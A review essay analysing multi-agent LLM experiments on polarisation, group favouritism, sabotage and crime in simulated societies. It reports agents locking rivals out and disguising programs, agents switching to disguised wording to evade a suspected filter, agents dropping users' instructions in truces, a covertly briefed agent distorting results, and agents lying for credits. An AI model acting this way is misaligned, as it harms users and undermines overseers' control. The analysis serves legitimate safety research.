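Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, tested whether a small number of stubborn agents can shift a population. They connected 104 agents in a network with about six neighbours each and usually made five of them extremists. An extremist's prompt fixed its answers at one end of a seven-point scale and told it to recruit others loudly and emotionally. The other agents had ordinary personas. The researchers measured opinions in three scenarios (a congressional election, a financial crisis and an epidemic) and used a repeated game in a fourth.

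The main measure was drift, meaning how far the population's average answer moved towards the extremists' answer from its level before the interaction. The election scenario had six questions, on matters such as voting, supporting an outsider candidate and sharing unverified claims of fraud:

| Underlying model | Drift after one round | Final drift | Agents near either end of the scale | Bimodality coefficient | Distance between extremists and others |
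| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 | 77% | 0.65 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 | 78% | 0.65 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 | 79% | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 0.90 | 42% | 0.54 | 3.36 |

Chen and colleagues describe the first three populations as polarised, partly because their bimodality coefficients exceed 0.555, the usual threshold for a distribution with two peaks. But the coefficient also rises when a distribution has a single, lopsided peak. If 60 of 100 agents answer 7, 20 answer 6, 10 answer 5, 5 answer 4 and 5 answer 3, the coefficient is about 0.74, even though the agents form only one camp.

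The other columns suggest something similar happened here. All the extremists in a scenario shared one profile, and most of the population ended up close to them. The researchers attribute the figures to a pull towards one pole that left a minority nearer the centre. By the definition used here, most of these agents moved together to one extreme. An experiment with two opposed groups of extremists would be a better test of polarisation.

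Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved nearly as far as the others in the first round, then mostly moved back, leaving the extremists isolated. A study that stopped after one round would have missed this reversal. None of the Claude agents refused to take part, so refusals don't explain the difference.

The number of extremists made little difference to how far the ordinary agents drifted. In the financial crisis, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they drifted by 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten, just under a tenth of the population. One agent in 104 may be enough to start a panic, but since the drift barely changed between one extremist and ten, it might have been similar with none. The researchers compared these results with a survey taken before any interaction, not with a population that discussed the crisis without extremists. During the rounds, agents also read a description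 of their surroundings and kept a diary of their beliefs, and either could have made them more alarmed.

The extremists' placement had a modest effect. With five extremists in random positions in the epidemic scenario, the average willingness to be vaccinated fell from 5.3 to 2.3. Across all six questions, drift ranged from 3.11 to 3.37 in five of the six combinations of placement and spreading rule. It reached 3.66 in the sixth, where the extremists held the best-connected positions and other agents could stop passing the message on. Holding those positions made no difference when agents never stopped passing it on.

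The repeated game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Unlike the opinion scenarios, it had a control, in which the same population played without extremists. Extremists told to betray their opponents reduced the cooperation rate from 95.4 to 83.0 per cent on GPT-5.5 and from 77.9 to 65.4 per cent on GLM-4.7.

Some of this fall would occur even if ordinary agents treated one another as before. With five extremists in random positions, about 5 per cent of all moves are the extremists' own, and another 5 per cent or so are ordinary agents' moves against them. If all those moves were betrayals, cooperation on GPT-5.5 would fall by roughly nine points. It fell by more than 12, so the ordinary agents probably cooperated a little less with one another. This loss of trust did not divide the population into opposed camps.

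### Communities with Schwartz values

Most of these experiments assign opinions, but Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assigned values in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*. They built communities of 4, 10 or 30 agents, all running on LLaMA-3.1-70B. To create each persona, a model wrote a story about an ethical dilemma that reflected one or more of Schwartz's values, and the agent then drew its values from the story. Some agents received one value and others two neighbouring ones, such as achievement and power. A control group had names and short backgrounds but no assigned values.

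The agents spent 25 rounds inviting one another to private conversations. Then each proposed two rules for the community, and the group discussed them briefly.

Without assigned values, the agents formed loose clusters with no clear theme, and many contacts ended after one or two conversations. Agents with a single value formed tight clusters with others like themselves and had few contacts outside them. Agents with two values also clustered, but some of them linked one cluster to another. These agents seem to have had something to discuss with both groups, as a person who cares about both achievement and power would.

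Huang and colleagues describe clustering rather than polarisation, since they don't report that the agents' values moved apart. The evidence for clustering is itself fairly thin, as it rests largely on a visual comparison of three networks. One cluster combined hedonism with conservation, which aren't adjacent on Schwartz's circle, so shared values can't fully explain who talked to whom.

Assigning values changed the proposed rules only a little. The researchers sorted the rules by the political philosopher they most resembled. Nearly 90 per cent of the control group's rules were "Rousseauian", meaning cooperative and based on consensus. With assigned values this fell to 80.3 per cent, while "Lockean" rules about individual rights and fair procedure made up 15.7 per cent. Agents that valued power or security were more likely to propose rules about hierarchy and order. The large majority of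 consensual rules still fits the pull towards agreement in the earlier experiments.

A community of 30 agents produces 60 rules. If each percentage came from one such community, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. The rules are also not independent observations, because the agents had just been talking to one another before writing them.

Huang and colleagues conclude that diversity makes a community more creative and better at governing itself. They base this on composite "emergence" scores that combine the depth of conversation, the quality of rules and resilience to problems. The scores rose with group size, the number of values per agent and the mix of values. But a composite score can rise even if only one of its parts does, and they report no significance tests. They also warn that extreme diversity causes instability, although their scores are highest for the most diverse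 groups.

The comparison with the control group is hard to interpret because agents with assigned values had a story and something to care about, whereas the control agents had almost nothing to discuss and mostly made polite small talk. The richer conversation may therefore reflect richer personas. Mixed communities also scored higher than communities whose members all shared one kind of value, which is a fairer comparison. However, all the results come from one model, and another model might respond differently to the same personas.

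### Division without different values

Agents can take sides even when they have no values to disagree about. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 64 agents into two groups and asked each agent to share points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns, each with a different split. Column 7 was neutral, and lower-numbered columns favoured the first recipient over the second.

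When both recipients belonged to the same group, the average choice stayed between columns 6.5 and 6.9. When the first recipient came from the agent's own group and the second from the other, the average fell to between 2.8 and 4.7. The agents' bias towards their own group was strongest when it harmed the other group least. It disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human.

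The agents in this task could not keep any points for themselves. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found that letting agents keep points greatly reduced favouritism. Each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another, and favouritism was the difference between the two amounts. Across the 12 OpenAI models with a sizeable effect, median favouritism was about six points when the groups differed only by an arbitrary label. It fell to about two when agents could keep points for themselves.

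Agents were influenced more by what they had seen their group do. After ten rounds of sharing, this history added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of 15 OpenAI models, even with points at stake. The effect extended to strangers with the same label. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. Favouritism almost vanished when the invented history showed the groups sharing evenly, and it reversed when the history showed the agent's own group favouring the other side. The agents seem to conform to a group's behaviour and to use a stranger's label to judge which group's behaviour to expect.

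Some of the newer models showed almost no favouritism in the ordinary version. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also divided them almost equally. But GPT-6 Astra responded strongly to an invented history in which the groups had favoured their own members, so its even-handedness depends partly on what it is shown.

An agent can favour its group without changing its views, so favouritism is different from polarisation. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) modelled how one could lead to the other. Their simulations used 100 simple learning agents, each with opinions on several issues and a level of trust in every other agent. Agreement builds trust, and an agent moves towards the opinions of those it trusts and away from the opinions of those it distrusts.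 This movement away, which simple averaging lacks, lets small differences grow into camps.

These camps formed even when agents had no bias towards a group. The researchers then gave every agent one of two meaningless labels and made some agents treat messages from their own group as more agreeable than they were. The camps were unrelated to the labels when this bias was weak or rare, but opinion and trust both divided along the labels once it was strong and common enough. At still higher levels of bias, agents trusted their own group regardless of its members' opinions.

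Caticha and colleagues also tested whether a language model updates its views in this way. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7 per cent of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86 per cent of 712. Those tests covered single updates by one model, so they do not show whether a population of language-model agents would divide as the simulated one did.

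## When agents sabotage one another

An agent commits sabotage when it deliberately damages or blocks another agent's work. Agents in opposed camps don't necessarily do this, since they can also ignore each other. Suppose the clinic's Rust agent installs its version of the booking program. An hour later the Go agent, which doesn't know the Rust agent exists, accidentally interferes by installing its own version over it. The Go agent commits sabotage if it then learns whose work it replaced and sets up a program to remove every new Rust version.

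Accidental interference can do as much damage as sabotage. Anthropic asked agents to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they blocked one another almost completely, and the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

Hard bargaining isn't sabotage either. An agent that rejects every offer may leave the other side worse off, but it doesn't damage that side's work. An agent that refuses to take part only withholds its own work, though this can delay agents that depend on it. The saboteur in the six-party negotiation game was told to wreck the talks, so its behavior is little evidence of what agents do unprompted.

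### Three copies of one model and one program

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on agents that cannot all finish their tasks, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Each episode ran as follows:

1. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer).
2. A fourth virtual machine ran a program written in Python. One copy had instructions to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript.
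3. The copies didn't know about one another at first. They had administrator rights on the shared machine but no ready-made way to exchange messages.
4. The researchers observed them for four hours and classified how the conflict ended.

Each model went through 120 episodes. All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the other agents while protecting their own work. They locked rivals out of the shared machine, wrote programs that repeatedly stopped the rivals' programs, and disguised their own programs as something harmless or as a rival's.

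Anthropic sorted the endings into four types:

| Ending | What happened | What the three users could get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | One agent locked the others out | One user's version |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | One user's version |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict | Depends on the terms |
| Unsettled | The conflict was still going after four hours | Nothing reliable |

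With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually reached some ending within two hours.

In many of the truces, agents apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their hostile programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

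But the 98 per cent figure counts episodes as truces even if they were not peaceful throughout. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action sooner. Comparing the harm the models did would require knowing how much work they destroyed and how long they kept rivals locked out.

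### Why shared values did not prevent sabotage

Because the three copies differed only in their tasks, conflicting goals were enough to produce sabotage in this setting. If each copy put its own user's request first, all three followed the same value but served different users. Giving agents the same values won't prevent such conflicts unless those values cover what to do when users' instructions clash.

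Agents may sabotage one another even when their tasks are compatible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the testing of Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, describes an unplanned case involving agents assigned to solve maths problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. All of them could in principle have solved their problems, but many stopped the agents they shared resources with, and tried to avoid being stopped by disguising their programs or launching decoys. Anthropic observed only one such case, and found agents stopping one another's programs in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored. Anthropic doesn't say whether this case inspired the August experiment.

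In both cases, agents misread what was happening to them. Some of the maths agents wrongly concluded that a filter was searching their reasoning for forbidden keywords, so they switched to a disguised vocabulary. In the code-migration experiment, an agent whose version kept disappearing had little evidence of why, and a rival following its own instructions can look just like an intruder. If the agent assumes it is under attack and defends itself, the others see its defence as an attack, which seems to confirm their suspicions.

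Anthropic reports that agents escaped this loop when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. It attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) instead emphasises overeagerness, and expects that with more aggressive training, increasingly subtle mistakes could cause surprising conflicts.

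The two explanations suggest different remedies. Telling agents about one another at the start should prevent a misunderstanding, but an overeager agent might carry on anyway. One Mythos Preview agent's reasoning shows some evidence of overeagerness. The agent considered revoking the others' access and noted that this was very aggressive and could harm "real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable. It had apparently realised that its rivals might be legitimate but was still considering a lockout. To separate the explanations properly, researchers could tell some groups of agents about all three instructions beforehand and check whether those agents sabotage one another less.

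### Truces that leave users unserved

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which they compared how well the program performed in each language, and the winner kept control of it. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent expected to win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to be seen choosing a measure for its own benefit. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat and dropped their users' instructions.

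*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that the agents' agreement succeeded only by discarding the requests of two of the three users, who had asked for Go and TypeScript. The agreement was therefore not a compromise, and the agents had gambled with instructions they had no right to give up.

The users might not have cared about performance, either. The clinic might want its booking program in Go because its only programmer knows Go. A faster Rust program would be a poor result, since nobody at the clinic could repair it.

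A contest would be more defensible if the users had agreed to it, or if someone responsible for the program had chosen the measure. Otherwise, the agents would do better to keep all three versions and let a person decide, even though nobody would get a finished program that day. Anthropic's truce rate includes both kinds of agreement, so it doesn't measure how often the users would have been satisfied.

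### When an agent should stop and ask

An agent that asks for help at every obstacle isn't much use. Anthropic reports that early users of Mythos 5 complained that it sometimes stopped complex work for unclear reasons. If the clinic's two agents are only trying to edit the same file, they can take turns without asking for help.

The choice between Rust and Go is different because the agents can't work out which instruction the clinic would withdraw. Only the people who gave the instructions can settle that. Continuing would also destroy another agent's work. Each agent should instead save its own version, leave the running program alone, and explain to its user what needs deciding. If the conflict has already broken the program and patients can't book, the agents could first restore the last working version, since that favours neither side and is easy to undo.

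The request also has to reach someone. The agents in Anthropic's experiment explained themselves in notes attached to the code and in text files, which a user expecting a finished program might not open for days. A direct message, or a rule that pauses the work until a person replies, would be more reliable.

Training agents to stop more readily also has risks. Anderson points out that developers want agents to avoid needless conflict without being easy to exploit or to draw into secret collusion. Training that makes agents harder to exploit may also make them more committed to their current goal and therefore harder for people to correct. One way to ease this tension is to distinguish between peers and users, since an agent can refuse a rival's demand to abandon its task and still stop when its own user tells it to.

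### A community with different values

The CIVA study by Zhang and colleagues does the opposite, keeping the agents' problem the same and changing their values. Most of the experiments gave every agent in a community the same value instruction, so they test which shared values help a community. Only the experiments that varied the share of instructed agents mixed different values.

An agent in CIVA can attack another to take its resources. If the attacker has $r_a$ units and the target has $r_b$, the chance of success is

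$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

An attack on an equally rich neighbour succeeds half the time, and an attacker with two more units of resources than its target succeeds 88 per cent of the time. A successful attack removes the victim from the community and gives its resources to the attacker, while a failed one carries no direct penalty.

Food is also effectively scarce, because the three factories together can produce slightly less than 25 units a day and the 25 agents need about one unit each. The workers at a factory share its output equally. With the published settings, each worker would receive 9.6 per cent of the factory's maximum output if there were three workers, and 8.1 per cent if there were eight. Each extra worker lowers the others' share, so agents gain when a colleague disappears. These rules make attacks unusually attractive, and Zhang and colleagues describe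 CIVA as a stress test.

Benevolence and security stabilised the community. When the researchers told all the agents to reject either value, the population quickly collapsed. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low throughout. Emphasising tradition also held back growth because agents were slow to accept newcomers, but they cooperated more and shared resources more equally. Conformity made almost no difference.

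Zhang and colleagues also estimated how close a community was to collapse. They measured the distance between the population at which it tends to settle and the lower level from which it tends not to recover. A larger distance means that the community can lose more agents and still recover:

| Value that half the agents were told to reject | Distance from collapse, in agents |
| --- | --- |
| None | 19.0 |
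| Tradition | 21.4 |
| Power | 11.2 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 |

Emphasising power was harmful, but rejecting it also made the community more fragile. Judging from the logs, this may be because agents told to reject power enforced equality so strictly that they had little incentive to expand, and the population continued to decline.

The benevolence result mainly shows the effect of removing a trained disposition. Without any instruction, GPT-4o already scored 5.48 for benevolence on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6. Telling the model to emphasise benevolence raised the score only to 5.93, while telling it to reject benevolence lowered the score to 1.21. By contrast, telling it to emphasise power raised its power score from 3.19 to 5.97. The instruction to reject benevolence also told agents to focus on their own advantage and disregard others' well-being, so some of the attacks that followed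 were close to what the agents had been told to do.

A value's effect was often out of proportion to the share of agents that held it. When every agent received the benevolence instruction, the average population was nearly twice as high as when three-quarters did. The exact tipping points are less certain. The paper's main text puts the abrupt change at about 25 per cent of agents for rejecting benevolence and about 75 per cent for emphasising power. The appendix puts the change for benevolence at about 50 per cent. For power, it reports that the population measure approaches zero at about 50 per cent, but also places the breakpoints nearer 75. The tests can't locate a threshold precisely because they used only 15 agents and three runs at each level, and the levels were far apart.

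Emphasising power also led agents to betray and deceive one another more, with a correlation of 0.87 for each behaviour. Telling agents to reject power had correlations of −0.87 with betrayal and −0.97 with deception. These correlations measure how consistently the behaviour changed with the instruction, not how common it was.

One agent without benevolence picked out a weaker neighbour and sent it misleading messages to lower its guard before attacking. Another demanded resources and attacked when its neighbour refused. Power was also associated with more cooperation (0.67), perhaps because agents seeking control still need allies. Benevolence was associated with sycophancy (0.79).

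The researchers checked 30 of the judge model's labelled excerpts by hand and found no errors, but they acknowledge that the judge and the agents, both OpenAI models, may share biases. Repeating the population experiments with a model from another company, Mistral, gave broadly similar patterns.

When every agent in CIVA values power, they still attack one another, because each wants power for itself. The Claude copies had a similar problem if each put its own user first. Shared values seem to prevent sabotage only when they give an agent a reason to care about the others or their work.

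### One dissenter among six coding agents

*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a small experiment in which one agent works against its team. Six agents, all running on OpenAI's small model gpt-5.1-codex-mini, analysed random networks and wrote a scientific report. One was the coordinator, and the others took turns across runs as auditor, report writer or leader of one of three simulations.

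In six of the 11 runs, one agent received a secret briefing to distort the results, for example by removing outliers on one side only. The briefing presented the distortions as scientific standards that the agent had to enforce even if the coordinator objected, and told it to be suspicious of its teammates. The experimenter disguised the instructions this way because the agent had refused direct instructions to commit fraud. The other five runs had no such agent.

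The dissenter's role affected what the team could do:

- As report writer, it documented one of its distortions as a proper method. The auditor checked that the distorted figures were consistent with one another and approved them.
- As leader of a simulation, it refused to correct its data in one run, although the coordinator demanded a correction six times. The team left its data out and submitted an incomplete report.
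- In another run, again as leader of a simulation, it got into a contest with the coordinator. Each wrote programs that automatically overwrote the other's work, which nobody had told them to do.
- As auditor, it used its access to change the other agents' code at least six times, and the final results were the distorted ones.

The dissenter committed sabotage when it deliberately overwrote its teammates' work, even though it was following what its briefing called good scientific practice. The coordinator also committed sabotage when it overwrote the dissenter's program, although it had better grounds. An act can be sabotage even if it is justified. A refusal to cooperate can also block other agents. The team lost a third of its study to one such refusal, which left its report incomplete.

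Six runs on one model and one task are far too few to estimate how often this would happen, but they show that a team can detect a distortion and still accept it if the agent responsible describes it as a method.

### Whether the set-up invites the conflict

In the code-migration experiment, the researchers created the conditions for sabotage by giving the agents incompatible tasks, administrator rights and no easy way to talk. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that clashing tasks and administrator rights rarely occur together in normal use. The percentages therefore describe how a conflict develops once it has begun, and can't be used to estimate how often real agents will come into conflict.

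Security specialists interviewed in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, some of whom run security companies, also emphasise the set-up. One recommends giving agents only the permissions their tasks require and having humans approve sensitive actions. Without administrator rights, the agents couldn't have locked one another out, and what Anthropic calls an ending by force would have been much less likely.

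The set-up can help explain why every model resorted to sabotage, but the differences in how the conflicts ended must come largely from the models. All of the models had the same rights and none had a messaging system, yet Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and Opus 4.6 usually did not. The agents that made peace communicated by leaving notes where the others would see them.

Better communication doesn't always prevent conflict either. The six coding agents had a shared log and personal outboxes, but two of them still overwrote each other's work. One of the two was told to distrust its team, however, so a channel may help more when all the agents are willing to use it. Appointing a leader isn't enough if the others can ignore it, as the dissenter ignored the coordinator's six demands. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of agents built a computer game, and naming one agent chief executive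 made little difference to the result.

Limited permissions would reduce the damage from sabotage, but the conflict would remain. Two agents with the ordinary right to install a program could still keep replacing each other's versions. Permissions can also be set up wrongly, as they were for the maths agents, which were put in the same folder by mistake.

A fairer test of the objection would run the code-migration task in four versions, with and without administrator rights and with and without a shared message board. If adding the message board alone stopped most of the sabotage, the agents' inability to communicate would be the main cause. If agents with a message board and full rights still locked one another out, better communication would not be enough, and developers would need to change the models or restrict what they can do.

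## What happens when models from different developers share one world

In most experiments so far, researchers made agents differ by assigning them values or adding other prompt text. If agents running on models from four companies receive the same rules instead, any consistent difference in their conduct must come mainly from the models' trained dispositions. Researchers can therefore use a mixed population to study how those dispositions interact, which they can't do with copies of one model.

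Such differences appeared in the moral debates of Sachdeva and van Nuenen, where GPT, Claude and Gemini assigned blame differently although nobody had given them values. Mixing models added little diversity in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, but each agent there had a cultural persona that specified its values.

### Preferences in different kinds of cooperation

*CoopValue* (Tang and Yeh, 2026) compared 24 models from eight families on 1,778 scenarios in which agents cooperate and two values conflict. The scenarios cover all 45 pairings of Schwartz's ten values, with about 40 scenarios for each pair.

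The scenarios also cover three kinds of cooperation: reciprocal, where each side expects something back; coopetitive, where the partners are also rivals; and altruistic, where one side helps without expecting a return. Suppose a clinic's agent must choose between helping another clinic's agent (benevolence) and finishing its own work first (achievement). It might help a partner that will return the favour, but not one that competes for the same patients. A single ranking of its values would then be wrong in one of the two cases.

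Tang and Yeh examined how the models' preferences vary with the kind of cooperation, and concluded that people should assess a model in interactive settings before choosing it for cooperative work. Because preferences vary this way, comparing model families on only one kind of cooperation could be misleading. But separate scenarios can't show what happens when agents have to live with one another's choices for two weeks.

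### Five towns with the same rules

Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI compared single-model and mixed-model groups in Emergence World, a simulated town with more than 40 locations. They ran five copies of the town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT agents.

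Every town had the same ten characters, with roles such as resource strategist and conflict mediator. An agent died if its energy reached zero, and recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agent deserved a grant. It could also ask for credits or steal them. The agents governed themselves by voting on proposals, which needed 70 per cent support to pass.

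The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the set-up also rewards some violence. Agents need both energy and influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain influence, then warns that physical violence is criminal. The towns therefore test how each model handles mixed signals as well as whether it obeys a plain rule. The prompt also tells each agent which model it runs on, so an agent might act to match what it has read about that model.

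| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate activity, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok | None, all dead within about 4 days | 183 | Few proposals before the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | None, all dead within 7 days | 2 | Proposals but no votes |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | Most active, with approval near 55% |

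The crime totals come from the announcement by Akkil and colleagues and aren't adjusted for the towns' different lifespans. Gemini's town had by far the most crimes, but it and Grok's town both averaged about 46 a day. GPT-5-mini's low total isn't evidence of good character, since its agents did too little to stay alive.

The 98 per cent approval rate in Claude's town is less informative than it looks. The proposer counts as one vote in favour, so a proposal passes automatically once six of the other nine agents support it. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so voting probably stopped in most cases as soon as a proposal passed, before the remaining three agents had voted.

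Akkil and colleagues describe approval in the mixed town as near gridlock, which they define as less than 55 per cent of votes in favour, but their announcement puts it in the healthy range of 55 to 85 per cent. Both descriptions could fit a figure close to 55 per cent. Disagreement didn't stop the town from making rules, since it added 15 articles to its constitution, more than the 12 in Gemini's town. Passing them would have become harder as agents died. If only living agents count, two votes out of three (67 per cent) would not have been enough, so the last three agents would have had to agree unanimously.

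The character Flora behaved very differently in each single-model town, which is good evidence that the model affects behaviour. Flora's instructions are to penalise inaction and to win allies or destabilise rivals. Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents when running on Claude. When running on Grok, Flora threatened another agent on the first day and stole that agent's credits five minutes later. In the mixed town, Flora ran on Gemini and burned down buildings.

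### The mixed town, agent by agent

The mixed town finished between the extremes, and the announcement suggests that mixing models may partly restrain runaway conflict. However, the result would also have fallen between the extremes if mixing had no effect. If each agent had fared as its model did in a single-model town, the five Claude and Gemini agents would have survived and the other five would have died, but only three of the ten survived.

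The same sum works for crime. Gemini's agents averaged 68.3 crimes each at home, Grok's 18.3 and GPT's 0.2, so the expected total is

$$3\times 68.3+3\times 18.3+2\times 0.2+2\times 0\approx 260$$

The town recorded 352. One run can't show that mixing made things worse, but it gives no support to the idea that mixing helped.

The breakdown by agent uses a narrower count, with 237 violations:

| Agent | Role | Model | Violence | Thefts | Arsons | Share of its actions |
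| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 77 | 9 | 28 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 66 | 11 | 25 | 3.1% |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Horizon | Explorer | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.07% |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.6% |
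| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Genome | Scientist | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The Gemini agents Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91 per cent. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed three, although its assigned role was to provoke conflict and included physical confrontation among its methods. Anchor's violation rate was a thirteenth of Flora's, so the underlying model doesn't fully determine how an agent behaves.

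Akkil and colleagues then compared each model's violation rate in the mixed town with its rate in its own town:

| Model | Own town | Mixed town | Violations in the mixed town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

The drop in Grok's violation rate is the most striking result. At the rate in Grok's own town, its three agents would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions, but they committed ten. Early deaths don't explain the drop, because the three agents took about 760 actions each, probably around twice as many as the average agent in Grok's own town.

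Whether Gemini improved in the mixed town depends on the measure. Its violations per action fell by about a fifth, but its three agents averaged 73 violations each, compared with at most 68 in the Gemini-only town. Two of the agents, Flora and Mira, were very active, which lowered the rate per action without reducing the number of violations. GPT-5-mini committed too few violations for its figures to be meaningful.

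Claude's violations rose from zero to three in 8,168 acts. Kade committed all three in one episode, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none. By the tenth day, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

Kade also had more opportunity to commit violations in the mixed town, where it took 4,122 actions, than in Claude's town, where it took 1,826. At the same rate of violations per action, it would have had about a one-in-four chance of committing none in Claude's town. If its three violations are counted as a single episode, that chance rises to almost two in three. The other nine agents in Claude's town also committed no violations, which strengthens the contrast, although they had no neighbour who kept burning down their homes.

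### How one agent became a crime wave

Press accounts made the change in Claude sound much larger. Newswav's *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, for example, reports that Claude agents in the mixed world contributed to the crime despite being peaceful in their own society. The claim rests on one agent, which committed two thefts and made one threat. The exaggeration began with the announcement, in which Akkil and colleagues wrote that Claude-based agents adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft".

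The reported crime totals for the single-model towns are more consistent. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) lists 683 crimes for Gemini, 183 for Grok and two for GPT-5-mini, matching the announcement. Euronews (2026) gives the same figures but rounds Gemini's to "over 680".

For the mixed town, there are three different totals:

- **352** is the figure in the announcement, and the likely source of the "over 350 crimes" in heise's *Research simulation*.
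- **237** is the total in the paper's breakdown by agent.
- **600** is the raw output of a language model that searched the logs for violations. It includes failed attempts, suspected lies and cases in which an agent merely mentioned a crime, so nobody should read it as a number of crimes.

The gap between 352 and 237 probably comes mostly from intimidation, which Akkil and colleagues include in their measure of public order on the project's GitHub page. The paper's stated rule is to count only successful punches, thefts and arsons, but its 237 violations include a threat by Kade. Under that rule, Kade committed two violations and Claude's rate would be 0.02 per cent.

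The paper's arson counts for Flora also conflict. The table gives 28, but another passage gives 56. According to the table, the whole town had 55, so the 56 may be a town total mistakenly attributed to Flora.

heise also describes the mixed town as combining the worst of all worlds. It had fewer crimes than Gemini's town and more survivors than Grok's or GPT-5-mini's, so that description is wrong on both counts. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* relays the researchers' explanation that the models committed crimes because they had ample time to evolve distinct personalities. Grok's town doesn't fit that explanation, because five of its agents had committed violations by the end of the first day.

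### Lies in the town without crime

Claude's town had no crimes but more confirmed lies than any other. In a typical lie, an agent told its neighbours that it was out of credits and would soon shut down, and asked each of them for one credit. The town's records showed that it still had credits.

To find such lies, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag suspicious statements, then checked them against the records of credits, votes and actions. They confirmed 18 lies in Claude's town, 12 in the mixed town, five in Gemini's, four in Grok's and none in GPT-5-mini's. In another 11 cases in Claude's town, agents spread false claims to see how others would react. The researchers did not count these because the agents had declared them as experiments.

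The check was necessary because, of 28 flags in the mixed town, seven were false alarms and nine could not be verified. The flagging model had sometimes marked agents' truthful reports of being robbed as lies.

Claude's lead in confirmed lies shrinks after adjusting for how long each town lasted. Grok's agents told four in about four days and Claude's told 18 in 15 days, so both towns averaged roughly one a day. Repetition also inflates the count, because the same lie told to five neighbours counts as five. All 29 flags in Claude's town came from about six episodes.

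Even so, the lies show that an agent can commit no crimes and still be dishonest. The agents may have avoided crimes because the descriptions of the tools for punching, stealing and arson all say that the act is illegal or criminal, whereas an agent can lie in ordinary conversation without seeing any such label. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the town's prohibitions, but they also define these lies as acts that break no explicit rule.

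The lies also appeared late. The flagging model found none in Claude's town during the first nine days. Akkil and colleagues conclude that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week. This is true of violence and survival, but a one-week test would also have given Claude's town a perfect score for honesty.

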